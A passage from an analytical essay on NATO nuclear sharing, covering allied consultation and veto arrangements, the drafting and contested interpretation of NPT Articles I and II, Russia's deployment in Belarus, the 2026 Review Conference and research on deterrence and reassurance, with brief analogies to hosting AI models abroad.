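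Not every ally wanted a say. In the mid-1950s some Danish officials worried that if the public learned Denmark could influence a nuclear decision, it would press the government to oppose using nuclear weapons. Norway, however, asked for the right to approve nuclear strikes on its own territory. In 1960 Norstad replied that commanders would obtain prior approval "to the maximum practicable extent", which left commanders to judge what was practicable.

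### The Athens guidelines and their escape clause

Most allies had no bilateral promise that they would share in the decision, and depended on what NATO could agree as a group. The United States resisted anything that looked like a group veto. A 1958 American defence paper warned that the deterrent would weaken if the Council, or a single ally, appeared able to forbid the use of atomic weapons. In April 1962 Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general, suggested weighted voting or a decision by a small group of states, but the United States accepted neither.

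Ministers meeting in Athens that May approved a set of guidelines instead. How far the United States would consult depended on what the Soviet Union had done:

- After a nuclear attack on NATO, the possibilities for consultation would be "extremely limited".
- After a large-scale conventional attack, the ministers "anticipated" that consultation would take place.
- After a smaller attack that conventional forces could not hold, the decision to use nuclear weapons would be subject to prior consultation in the Council.

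Consultation was subject to a general qualification, "time and circumstances permitting". A US Senate committee report concluded in 1985 that this made consultation optional and that the chain of command could release weapons without it.

The guidelines still had some value because they were firmest about limited attacks, when governments would have had the most time to talk and the allies had the most reason to fear an American overreaction. But the United States would judge whether time and circumstances permitted consultation, and the ministers did not agree on a procedure for reaching a decision. Five months later, during the Cuban missile crisis, Washington hardly consulted its allies. Kennedy did not break the guidelines, since he did not use a nuclear weapon, but Europeans could see how little time they might have for consultation.

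The ministers announced only that new procedures would let all members exchange information about the role of nuclear weapons. American officials had said beforehand that the guidelines would not replace a more ambitious proposal to give NATO its own medium-range missiles, according to *Nuclear Arms* (1962), an article in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*.

### Why planning together won over a shared fleet

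The missile proposal developed into the Multilateral Force, a planned fleet of ships with crews drawn from several allied countries. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, Europeans began to doubt that a president would use nuclear weapons on their behalf, and the force was meant to address that fear. A veto could not address it, because a veto only lets an ally stop a launch, and a worried ally needed a share of the power to order one.

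Nobody found a workable way to share the decision to launch. If every member of the force had to agree, each new member would add another veto, making a launch less likely. If a majority could decide, the missiles could be launched over an American objection. Klaus Knorr, a nuclear strategist, ran into this problem in 1963 with a plan under which all 15 allies would agree on policy by consensus in peacetime and five would decide by majority vote in war. The three of those five without nuclear weapons could have outvoted the United States and Britain. If the United States had kept a veto, the fleet would have given Europeans expensive ships but no protection against American hesitation.

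The Soviet government opposed the fleet, which also became an obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, may have been less worried in private. According to a Polish party transcript in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018), the Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, told colleagues in November 1964 that Khrushchev had thought the force might keep West Germany from getting its own nuclear weapons. Gomułka strongly disagreed with Khrushchev and was justifying Khrushchev's recent removal from power, so he may have exaggerated. By December 1965, the *New York Times* was reporting the end of the Multilateral Force.

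Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had suggested that defense ministers study how the allies could take a larger part in nuclear planning. Ministers from ten countries met in November 1965, and a working group of five met four times the following year. In December 1966 the allies set up a permanent Nuclear Planning Group of seven, under a policy committee open to all allies. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other eligible allies took turns in the remaining three.

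The records in NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017) show that a seat in the group gave ministers a part in discussing nuclear policy. At the first meeting, in Washington in April 1967, McNamara led a discussion of the alliance's strategic forces and missile defence. The Turkish minister led one on atomic demolition charges, which NATO might have exploded on its own territory to slow an invasion, and the German minister raised the role of host countries. The ministers commissioned further studies and agreed to meet again in Ankara that September.

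This was a much smaller concession than a share in a missile fleet, which is probably why it succeeded. The United States could reveal more of its plans without giving up its authority to release the weapons or changing its law on warheads, and the allies did not have to pay for ships or agree on a voting rule. The allies also gained influence over peacetime plans, which limit the options that commanders can offer a president in war. A consultation body for AI might offer hosts a similar benefit. But the NATO group did little for an ally that feared the president would refuse to act, since the final decision remained American.

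In 1968 the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected. These were the countries on or from whose territory the weapons would be used and those that provided the warheads or delivery systems, so the United States qualified too. The same year, NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, sent members a questionnaire about who would make the final decision and how. The other allies found much common ground, but the United States chose not to reply. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, explained to Brosio in February 1969 that detailed procedures could paralyse the alliance and tempt the Soviet Union to test its resolve.

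Laird's argument is reasonable up to a point, since an enemy could exploit a rule that required 14 governments to answer before anyone fired. It also suited the United States, which would make the decision if there were no rule. Canadian and British representatives had suggested giving the allies a veto after the president released the weapons, and American officials rejected that outright.

### France stays outside

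France took no part in creating the Nuclear Planning Group and is still the only ally outside it. Earlier in 1966, it had announced its withdrawal from NATO's integrated military command. France's own nuclear weapons partly explain its refusal to join, since it had less need of American reassurance and membership might have brought pressure to discuss its own plans. But Britain also had nuclear weapons, and it joined. President de Gaulle had wanted a share in running the alliance's strategy, and in 1958 he had proposed that the United States, Britain and France form a directorate. The proposal found little support, and a committee that advised on American plans was a poor substitute. The French case suggests that consultation satisfies a country mainly when it has accepted that another country will decide.

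France was no more willing to give its allies a say over its own weapons. In 1974 it deployed the Pluton, a short-range missile that it would probably have fired at targets in West Germany. The West Germans asked for the kind of consultation they had with the Americans and the British. President François Mitterrand did not pledge to consult them until February 1986, and the two governments had still not worked out how to do it when the Cold War ended.

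### The consensus rule today

The remaining allies now have more say, on paper, than the Athens guidelines gave them. According to NATO's 2022 factsheet, a nuclear mission needs explicit approval from the Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. Every ally except France now belongs to the group, which works by consensus, so in theory any member could block a mission. During the Cold War the group dealt with peacetime planning and had no real part in wartime decisions.

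Majnemer finds this official position puzzling, since the United States spent decades resisting such a veto. The rule would have some practical effect, because several allies that host no bombs, including Poland and the Czech Republic, would support a nuclear strike with tanker aircraft, reconnaissance or attacks on air defences, and they might refuse to help with a mission the group had not approved. But the United States could use its own aircraft for these tasks, and the right code would unlock the weapons whether or not the allies had voted.

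The group has recently become more visible. In June 2026 its ministers agreed to modernise NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning (NATO, 2026). The UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow* noted that this was their first such statement since 2007. But Kamp (2025), in a paper on nuclear strategy, complains that the debate has largely ignored how the allies should approve the use of nuclear weapons.

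### Whether a host could stop the United States

Chatham House argues that hosts can prevent nuclear use if they really want to, because they control the bases and can object to particular scenarios during planning. On this view, a host using a weapon without American consent is a greater concern than the United States using one without the host's consent.

Majnemer is more sceptical that a host could block a weapon's use. A host can order its own pilots to stand down, but the United States could try to bypass the host's consent by flying in its own nuclear-capable aircraft or flying the bombs out to another country. To stop this, the host would have to close its airspace or obstruct American aircraft and personnel on the ground, and it is unclear whether any host would be able or willing to do that during a war.

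In 1983, before American cruise missiles arrived in Britain, British ministers considered insisting on a dual key, which would have moved Britain from "joint decision" to "joint control". They decided against it, partly because the demand would have implied they had lost confidence in the Americans. They also expected Italy to ask for the same.

Britain still had some leverage without a key. The preferred plan was to drive the missiles to firing areas outside the base, which required help from the national authorities. The US Senate committee's 1985 report called this an "effective potential veto". The veto was incomplete, because crews could also launch from inside the base, and in an emergency the supreme commander had standing authority to disperse the missiles without asking.

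A host country can disrupt a base on its soil, as Turkey did after the attempted coup of July 2016. The Turkish commander of Incirlik was reportedly involved in the coup, and the authorities cut off the base's electricity. The facilities holding the American bombs ran on back-up power for five days. Turkey was acting against the plotters, but a host government could use similar measures to make it difficult for the United States to mount an operation from the base, at least if the government acted early.

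The disagreement is partly about what counts as a veto. A host has a dependable veto over its own aircrews. Its power to stop American crews depends on how much force it would risk using against an ally, and on whether it learns of the plan before the aircraft leave. It has no veto over American missiles fired from submarines or from the United States, so even a successful refusal might only change which weapon the president used.

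## How nuclear sharing was justified under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the mid-1960s the United States wanted a worldwide treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it also wanted to keep training West German, Italian, Dutch and other allied crews to drop American bombs. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, had to accommodate both aims. Governments and lawyers still disagree about whether it does so.

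### What Articles I and II forbid

The treaty classes the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, and all other members as non-nuclear-weapon states. The second group includes every country that hosts American bombs today, apart from Britain, which may host some.

Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. They also may not help a non-nuclear-weapon state in any way to make nuclear weapons, acquire them by other means, or gain control over them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive such a transfer, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or accept help in making them.

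The treaty defines neither "transfer" nor "control", and Articles I and II do not mention bases, training, planning or aircraft. Article I forbids helping a non-nuclear state acquire control of nuclear weapons, but the ban on accepting help in Article II covers only manufacture. Read literally, the treaty might therefore forbid the United States from giving a Dutch pilot training that the Netherlands could lawfully accept.

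### How Washington and Moscow reached the wording

Most of the negotiation took place in Geneva, in an eighteen-nation committee co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) traces the drafting through American, NATO and UN records. The American draft of August 1965 would have barred nuclear states from transferring weapons into the "national control" of non-nuclear states. It would also have banned any step that gave more states or organisations an "independent power" to use them. A jointly owned NATO force could have met these terms as long as the United States kept a veto.

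The Soviet draft came a month later and would have denied non-nuclear states any right to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. Spurgeon Keeny, who worked on the National Security Council staff, warned that this wording would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements too. He guessed that Moscow might drop it if Washington gave up the Multilateral Force, the proposed allied missile fleet.

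Moscow was chiefly worried about West Germany. In 1963 Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, predicted that members of a shared force would start by deciding unanimously and later switch to majority voting, which would remove the American veto. He did not object to the arrangements NATO already had. The Soviet Union also had a reason to tolerate the stationing of nuclear weapons on allies' territory, because it had kept its own in East Germany since 1958 (Alberque, 2025, *China's Underwhelming Effort to Undermine NATO's Nuclear Deterrent*).

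The US and Soviet governments settled most of the matter in New York in September 1966. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that Washington was willing to assure Moscow that the fleet would not be built. Gromyko accepted that the treaty should list what it prohibited rather than what it allowed, and that it should cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carried them. According to Alberque, they also agreed that the treaty would not deal with control over nuclear weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off". A small working group then spent about a week on the text.

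| | Gave up | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Multilateral Force and anything resembling it | Room for its existing bases, allied training, two-key arrangements and nuclear planning with allies |
| Soviet Union | Draft language against allied "participation", "access", training and "emplacement" | A ban on transfers through a group of states, which closed West Germany's likeliest route to nuclear weapons |

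The treaty's final text refers to "control" without the words "national" or "independent", which were in the American draft. Later critics could therefore argue that partial control counts as control.

On 10 October Gromyko confirmed that the text should not ban consultation among allies, but he reserved the right to raise the subject again. President Johnson approved the draft, although he reportedly saw "not one chance in a hundred" that the Soviets would accept it. By December the two sides had agreed on everything except the inspection of civilian nuclear facilities.

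### The American answers of April 1967

The West German government wanted to know exactly what the Soviets had accepted. William Foster, who led the American side of the working group, went to Bonn in January 1967 and answered twelve questions. He said the Soviets might not be enthusiastic about some American interpretations, but they had agreed that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. Allies could own delivery vehicles and train on them as long as the vehicles carried no real warheads.

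The United States reduced the twelve questions to four and discussed its answers with the NATO allies in early April. On 28 April Foster gave the document to Alexei Roshchin, his Soviet co-chair in Geneva, who accepted it without comment. The Johnson administration put the same answers before the Senate on 9 July 1968. One concerned whether a future united Europe could inherit British or French weapons. The other three justified nuclear sharing, and together they amount to this argument:

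1. The treaty deals only with what it prohibits, and members may do anything else.
2. It prohibits the transfer of nuclear weapons and of control over them. It does not deal with delivery vehicles, or with allied consultation and planning.
3. Stationing American weapons on allied territory transfers neither the weapons nor control over them.
4. An ally would receive a weapon only after a decision to go to war, and the treaty would then no longer be "controlling".
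5. Nuclear sharing is therefore lawful in both peace and war.

### Stationing, training and planning in peacetime

Relying on the treaty's silence is reasonable, since states are generally free to do what no rule forbids, and Gromyko had accepted that principle. But the silence does not show how far the treaty's prohibitions extend. Article I bans helping a non-nuclear state "in any way" to acquire control of nuclear weapons, and training a Belgian pilot to take over an American bomb in wartime might count as such help. The training is harmless if the wartime handover is lawful but prepares a breach if it is not, so the peacetime argument depends partly on the wartime one.

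The meaning of "transfer" is also open to dispute. Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, starts with dictionary definitions because the law of treaties puts ordinary meaning first. Transferring something can mean moving it from one place to another, in which case flying a bomb from the United States to Germany is a transfer. It can also mean handing over possession or control, both of which the United States keeps in peacetime. Hood finds that the treaty's purpose does not settle which meaning applies, because the two sides disagree about what counts as proliferation.

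The narrower meaning of "transfer" fits Article I better, because the article forbids transfer *to a recipient*. If a bomb is moved to an American vault abroad and American personnel hold the means to open it, nobody else has received the bomb. The host country provides the site and guards its perimeter, but it cannot lawfully take possession of the weapon.

This defence was weaker for allied aircraft on alert, which could carry complete American bombs in peacetime. Foster's assurance about training without real warheads did not cover these aircraft, so the United States had to rely on its guards and coded locks to show that it had kept control.

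"Control" can mean power over something or a restraining influence on it. Hood applies both meanings to allied planning and reaches no firm answer, because an ally in the Nuclear Planning Group has some influence but cannot direct the outcome. A host's power to ground its own pilots is a clearer case of restraint. If restraint counts as control, any host with a dependable veto has received control that Article I forbids the United States to give.

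In Geneva, Britain's delegate proposed a narrower test, under which proliferation meant that a state could fire nuclear weapons "without the explicit and concurrent decision of a nuclear weapon state". A host could hold a veto under that test, because a veto cannot launch a weapon. This reading seems more sensible for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, since the broad reading would prohibit a veto that adds a safeguard against using them. But the British wording did not go into the treaty.

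### The wartime argument

Nuclear sharing in the strict sense is meant to let allied crews deliver the bombs, which is also the hardest part to defend. Giving an allied crew an unlocked bomb would be a transfer under either definition, so it is lawful only if the treaty has stopped applying by then.

Hood concludes that the treaty would still apply in wartime. It contains no exception for war. Article X lets a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the member must give three months' notice and explain why. This suggests that a country's obligations continue unless it chooses to withdraw. A host country about to receive a bomb in a crisis could not wait three months.

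Hood also cites draft articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2011. Under these articles, an armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty. They are not binding and appeared four decades after the NPT entered into force, but they support the same conclusion.

A 1985 declaration by the treaty's members is less convincing evidence for Hood's claim that they agreed Articles I and II apply in wartime. It called strict observance of the articles central to preventing further proliferation "under any circumstances", but that phrase describes the members' shared objective, and the NATO countries that joined the consensus kept their wartime plans. Hood reads other parts of the declaration more cautiously, noting that members only "acknowledged" each other's claims to have complied.

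The best evidence for the American position is the understanding that Rusk and Gromyko reached in New York in 1966. It made practical sense, since neither government expected the NPT to guide its decisions during an all-out nuclear exchange. But the understanding referred to "general war", which is narrower than the "decision to go to war" in the American answers. NATO also planned to use a few nuclear weapons in a conventional war in the hope of preventing a general one. Allied aircraft might have delivered some of those weapons, and the understanding did not clearly cover that use.

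The United States also owes its duties under Article I to countries that might have no part in the war. Even if Washington and Moscow could release each other from the treaty, they could not waive the duties they owe to Mexico or Sweden. In July, China's state news agency called the wartime argument "particularly absurd and hazardous", because governments had drafted the treaty to avert nuclear war (Xinhua, 2026). Xinhua is a partisan source, but the wartime argument is NATO's weakest.

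The problem affects only the bombs meant for allied aircraft, which are about half of those in Europe. American crews would deliver the rest, so the United States would never need to hand them over.

### Did the drafters agree to allow sharing?

Alberque argues that the two superpowers wrote the treaty to be compatible with NATO's arrangements. He was an arms-control official at NATO when the paper appeared in 2017, although it gives his personal views. His case rests mainly on what Soviet negotiators did. They removed the language that threatened training and two-key arrangements, and they did not dispute the American answers they received in April 1967. For the rest of the negotiations, Soviet speakers in Geneva did not mention NATO's arrangements. The Soviet government also planned to delay its own ratification until it had heard what the US administration told Congress.

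Hood accepts much of this history but doubts its legal force. Under the rules of treaty interpretation, drafting records count only if they show an understanding that all the negotiating states shared, so a private understanding between two of them is not enough, even if those two wrote the text.

The Soviet Union may not have fully agreed with the American interpretation. In April 1968 Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, told the defense secretary that Articles I and II did not "explicitly" sanction NATO's deployments because the Soviets would not endorse them. He did not expect the Soviets to contradict the American interpretation in public, but he added that this did not mean they would agree with it. The Americans had warned them that official opposition would cause "a very serious problem". In international law, silence can amount to consent when a state would be expected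 to object, but silence after such a warning is weaker evidence of consent than a signed statement.

The United States shared its interpretation of the treaty with its NATO allies and, according to an earlier legal study that Hood cites, some "key delegations", but deliberately kept it from the public until after the signing ceremony. By the time the Senate received it, 56 states had signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing the American position, and that allied use of nuclear weapons in wartime went against Sweden's reasons for joining.

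Hood concludes that the articles are deeply ambiguous about stationing, training and joint planning, and that only the wartime handover is clearly unlawful. Hood had expected the treaty to ban sharing altogether, which makes the finding of ambiguity more credible. Mika Hayashi, another legal scholar, concluded in 2021 that the treaty permits NATO's practice. Hood objects that Hayashi relied on secondary accounts of the negotiations and considered only what states had done since 1995.

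The evidence on stationing, however, favours NATO more than Hood allows. The Soviet proposals of 1965 were UN documents, so any delegation could see that their stricter language had been dropped. India noticed, and its delegate complained that nobody had tried to deal with stationing weapons in other countries or training foreign troops to use them. In 1968 Mauritius made a similar complaint about storage and transport. Czechoslovakia praised the text for leaving no loopholes, but as a Soviet ally it had good reason to praise a joint Soviet–American draft.

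The wartime handover is different because the committee never discussed it after receiving the joint text, and the American interpretation was not yet public. Alberque's evidence shows what the United States wanted and the Soviet Union tolerated, but it cannot show that the other members accepted a treaty that would lapse when war began.

### The non-aligned states, Russia and China object

Many countries outside the two blocs had wanted a much stricter treaty. India objected in Geneva that there could not be three categories of nations: those with nuclear weapons, their allies, and everyone else. Latin American states proposed a text that would have prohibited storing or deploying anyone's nuclear weapons on a member's territory. That text was not adopted, which weakens the claim that the treaty they signed also prohibits this.

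The treaty's members review it every five years, and nuclear sharing has come up repeatedly. The first review conference, in 1975, declared that all parties had faithfully observed Articles I and II, although both superpowers were openly stationing weapons abroad. Yugoslavia let the declaration pass but recorded its disagreement. In 1985 Peru pointed out that some nuclear states had declared that they intended to hand over control of weapons in a war, and Sri Lanka argued that moving a weapon into another country was already a transfer. In 1995 the Philippines questioned whether the Netherlands was a nuclear or a non-nuclear state.

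Such objections never produced an agreed ban, but they did stop NATO from claiming that decades of practice had settled the question in its favour, since later practice changes the meaning of a treaty only if it shows that the parties agree. In 2022 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called sharing a "clear violation". *2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a survey by the Indian defence research institute IDSA, reports that South Africa said more cautiously in 2024 that deployments abroad conflicted with the spirit and objectives of the treaty, "if not the letter".

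NATO governments reply that the United States always keeps command of the weapons in peacetime and that sharing gives allies less reason to build their own. The second point may be true, but it is an argument for the policy and does not help interpret the word "transfer" in the treaty.

For decades Russia avoided accusing NATO of breaching the treaty. It first did so at a preparatory meeting in 2014, and in April 2015 it told the Review Conference that NATO breached Articles I and II by training soldiers from non-nuclear states and including them in nuclear planning. That charge is hard to reconcile with the bargain of 1966, when Soviet negotiators gave up their language on the same subjects. Gromyko had reserved the right to raise consultation again, but he had not said that the treaty already banned it.

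China's most detailed case against nuclear sharing appeared in July 2024, when two Chinese organisations presented a report in Geneva with the Chinese delegation in attendance. The report's first argument was that deploying weapons abroad and preparing allies to deliver them is a "special form" of proliferation. Alberque answers that no host has ever acquired or been able to use the weapons stationed on its soil, and that training pilots to load and release a bomb does not teach them how to build one.

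The report also argues that NATO cannot exempt its arrangements because they are older than the treaty. Alberque replies that the United States has never claimed such an exemption. The dates matter only as evidence that the drafters knew about sharing when they chose the treaty's wording. But NATO's own statements encourage this misunderstanding. In April 2026 the alliance again stressed that sharing predated the treaty, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO defends nuclear deterrence while blasting Russia and China* (2026).

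The Chinese report also argues that many countries did not know about nuclear sharing during the negotiations. Alberque finds this hard to believe, because newspapers and UN delegates had discussed NATO's nuclear arrangements for years. He is right that the bases and weapons were known, but the report has a better case on the American legal interpretation, which Washington did not publish until after the signing. The report also argues that the treaty remains binding in war, and it has the stronger legal case on that point. Its last argument, that sharing is out of date, is political rather than legal.

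### The turn to Article VI

Because Articles I and II are ambiguous, Hood advises opponents of sharing to rely on Article VI, which obliges every member of the treaty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice has said that states must also conclude those negotiations. Hood argues that NATO's members did not have to end sharing when they joined the treaty, but that steady progress towards disarmament would have required them to start giving it up long ago.

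This argument avoids the dispute over what "transfer" means, but Article VI does not specify which weapons must go first. NATO can also answer that the United States has withdrawn nearly all the weapons it had in Europe at the Cold War peak, a larger proportional cut than many disarmament plans would demand. Hood's argument is stronger against new deployments, because neither NATO nor Russia can easily describe preparing additional bases or recruiting new partners as progress towards disarmament.

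### Russia does the same in Belarus

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Belarus held a vote on a new constitution that removed its ban on nuclear weapons. That August, at the Review Conference, Russia repeated its claim that NATO's practice was contrary to Articles I and II. In March 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that he would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. In April, Russian instructors began training Belarusian crews for Su-25 aircraft and Iskander missiles. Putin said in June that the first warheads had arrived, and President Alexander Lukashenko reported in December that the deliveries were complete.

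Putin's legal defence was brief. He said that the Americans had placed weapons with their allies for decades and trained allied pilots to use them, and that Russia and Belarus would "do the same" without violating their obligations.

Putin's claim that training allied crews is lawful contradicts Russia's accusations of 2015 and 2022. If those accusations were right, Russia has itself been in breach of the treaty since April 2023. NATO's members can condemn the deployment as a threat to Poland and Ukraine, but they can't easily call it illegal without weakening the legal case for their own nuclear sharing. The non-aligned states can object to both arrangements without contradicting themselves.

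Russia criticised NATO sharing again in its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, as IDSA's survey shows, so Alberque's claim that it abandoned its campaign after 2023 is only partly true. But the report described sharing as a threat to Russian security and strategic stability, an objection that is easier to reconcile with having Russian weapons in Belarus.

Rivals can use this precedent as well as allies. The American argument depends on who guards the weapons, who holds the codes and who can authorise their use. Putin drew the same conclusion about Belarus without publishing comparable details, and outsiders have little means of checking the arrangements there. Other countries could therefore call an arrangement nuclear sharing while giving the host more control, or much less of a say, than NATO's hosts have.

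Similarly, if the United States justified placing AI models abroad by saying that American staff kept custody of the weights, China could say the same about Chinese models in a third country. Each government would have an interest in accepting the other's claim, even if nobody could verify it.

France has also begun to involve allies more closely in its nuclear deterrent. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence" with eight European partners, including Germany, Poland and Britain. Partners can join French nuclear exercises and temporarily host parts of France's strategic air force, but the French president alone would decide on nuclear use. This would be lawful in peacetime under the American reading of the treaty from 1967. In wartime, it would be easier to defend than NATO's arrangement if French crews delivered the weapons.

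### The 2026 Review Conference

These developments made sharing a prominent subject when the treaty's members met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026. In its *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on nuclear states to end sharing as soon as possible, bring home all weapons deployed abroad, and build no new infrastructure for nuclear weapons in non-nuclear countries. The United States and the Netherlands had submitted reports defending the existing arrangements. In a paper published before the conference, Mattelaer (2026) argued that criticism from Russia and China conflicted with the historical record and with the two countries' own behaviour.

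The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, looked for wording that everyone could accept. Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reprints the paragraph on sharing from his revised draft of 13 May. The paragraph noted "ongoing discussion" of "longstanding and evolving" sharing arrangements and encouraged further dialogue on Articles I and II, without calling sharing lawful or unlawful. Several NATO members objected even to this, and some wanted the document to credit sharing with preventing proliferation.

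According to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), by the third revision the drafters had reduced the passage to a noncommittal acknowledgement of "existing and evolving" arrangements, and they removed it from the fourth. Sethi and Samudra found the omission unsurprising so soon after the French announcement. They also note that Russia and Belarus were practising the delivery of nuclear munitions during the conference.

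Even after the deletion, Viet chose not to put the final draft to a decision, and the conference ended without an outcome document for the third time in a row (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Sharing was not the main cause. According to Flatoff and Kimball, in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused.

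The fourth revision no longer mentioned nuclear sharing, so it would not have changed the law on the subject even if the members had adopted it. The conference neither endorsed nor condemned NATO's arrangements. The next Review Conference is due in 2031.

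## What nuclear sharing reassured and what it withheld

Governments have kept nuclear sharing going through decades of legal criticism because they think it is useful. Supporters claim that American weapons deter an attack on the host, ease its fear of abandonment, and keep it from building its own bomb. A host could get one of these benefits without the others. The Soviet Union never attacked West Germany, for example, but West German leaders spent much of the Cold War worrying that the Americans would leave.

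### Deterring an attack

A promise to fight a nuclear war for another country is hard to believe. Political scientists describe two ways to make it more credible. A state can tie its hands by signing a public treaty, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. Or it can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a base with nuclear weapons on the ally's soil.

*To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) compares the deterrent effects of hosting another country's nuclear weapons and having a nuclear-armed ally. It identifies 23 publicly known deployments of nuclear weapons abroad by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1945 and 2000. The difference in the likelihood of attack between host countries and other countries was statistically negligible. Having a nuclear-armed ally did make an attack less likely,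 and such alliances deterred attacks far better than ordinary ones. *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, the journal article it summarizes, also reports a significant deterrent benefit from formal alliances with nuclear states.

Cold War Europe fits this pattern. Norway refused to host nuclear weapons in peacetime, while West Germany hosted thousands. Both belonged to NATO, and the Soviet Union attacked neither.

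Governments do not choose hosts at random, which limits the finding. If the United States sent weapons mainly to the allies in greatest danger, an equal rate of attack could mean that the weapons offset a higher risk. Researchers can adjust for the dangers they can measure, but they probably cannot measure them all. The study also counts weapons that only the owner's forces would deliver, so it cannot show whether giving allied pilots a role adds to deterrence. Even so, it makes it hard to argue that a treaty guarantee deters only when bombs are nearby.

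The military case for the bombs is that they give NATO options short of all-out retaliation. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, doubts that the bombs could get through Russian air defences, though the stealthy F-35 may help. Russia could also destroy all the American bombs in Europe, and the aircraft meant to carry them, by striking seven air bases, according to Alberque (2026) in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*. Alberque proposes spreading the aircraft over many more airfields early in a crisis.

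### Calming the allies

Governments may station weapons abroad to reassure an ally, but the ally may not feel reassured. Sorg's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Foreign Deployed Nuclear Weapons*, examines both why governments deploy these weapons and whether allies feel reassured by them. Using a new dataset of American deployments, Sorg finds that the United States tended to place weapons where it wanted to reassure allies that might otherwise have acted independently. The pattern also fits a wish to project military power, but not the theory that Washington was mainly trying to deter attacks on the host countries.

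Sorg and Julian Wucherpfennig studied the effects on public opinion using existing survey data and an experiment in Germany and the Czech Republic. The experiment dealt with a withdrawal of American forces in Germany and a new deployment in the Czech Republic. They found that both nuclear weapons and ordinary troops made citizens see less need for defence, but did not necessarily make them feel better protected. The two findings are compatible because people who think an American presence makes more defence spending unnecessary may also distrust the United States or fear that the base will become a target.

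People used to call for the bombs' removal because they feared becoming a target. Van Hooft reports that this opposition largely faded after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to a survey that Majnemer cites, attitudes to nuclear weapons in Germany and the Netherlands also became more favourable, but majorities in both countries still opposed using them, even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. Voters may therefore welcome the bombs as a symbol but still want their government to refuse to use them.

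### Keeping allies from building their own

In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, Reiter (2014) reasons that a threatened state has a motive to build a bomb if it fears abandonment, and that foreign nuclear weapons on its soil may reduce that motive. But the state may refuse the weapons if it fears entrapment, where its protector drags it into a war it would rather avoid. Reiter tested three kinds of commitment statistically and found strong evidence that stationed nuclear weapons reduced the motive to build a bomb, very limited evidence that alliances did, and no evidence that foreign troops did.

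*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) gives more credit to the promise itself. It combines a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concludes that security guarantees make states significantly less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had disagreed about this. According to *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Gartzke and Kroenig, 2014), Bleek and Lorber used better data and traced the reasons for the conflicting results.

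In *Atomic Assurance* (2018), a book of case studies, Lanoszka offers a third view, arguing that allies judged an American promise mainly by the number of American troops on their soil and cared less about tactical nuclear weapons. In 1977, for instance, when President Jimmy Carter was planning to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea, a South Korean nuclear scientist asked the American ambassador for the same "nuclear umbrella" that Japan had. The request baffled the ambassador, since South Korea was already an American ally and hosted American nuclear weapons.

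These studies agree that American protection can slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but they disagree about which part of it matters. One likely reason is that the main hosts had a treaty, American troops and nuclear weapons together, so their effects are hard to separate. Reiter's result is the most favourable to nuclear sharing, but like Fuhrmann and Sechser's study, it concerns weapons stationed abroad in general, whether or not allied forces would deliver them.

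In *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser also studied why states stationed nuclear weapons abroad. They found that protecting allies and projecting power mattered most, while preventing proliferation played little role. This casts some doubt on the claim that Washington designed sharing to stop allies from building bombs, although their data also cover Soviet and British deployments. It does not contradict Reiter, because a deployment could discourage a weapons programme even if its planners had other aims.

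The record is mixed. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, notes that 12 of the 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. They included South Korea, Taiwan, France, Britain and West Germany, which all hosted large American forces and American nuclear weapons. Miller argues that if reassurance worked anywhere, it should have worked there. Britain is a weak example, since it tested its bomb in 1952, two years before the first American weapons arrived. South Korea and West Germany are better examples. Only Britain and France of the 12 ended up with arsenals, so why the others stopped also matters.

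### Why West Germany gave up the option

West Germany looked for another route to the bomb even though it had nearly everything the United States could offer an ally: a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops, American nuclear weapons from 1955, and training for its own forces to deliver them.

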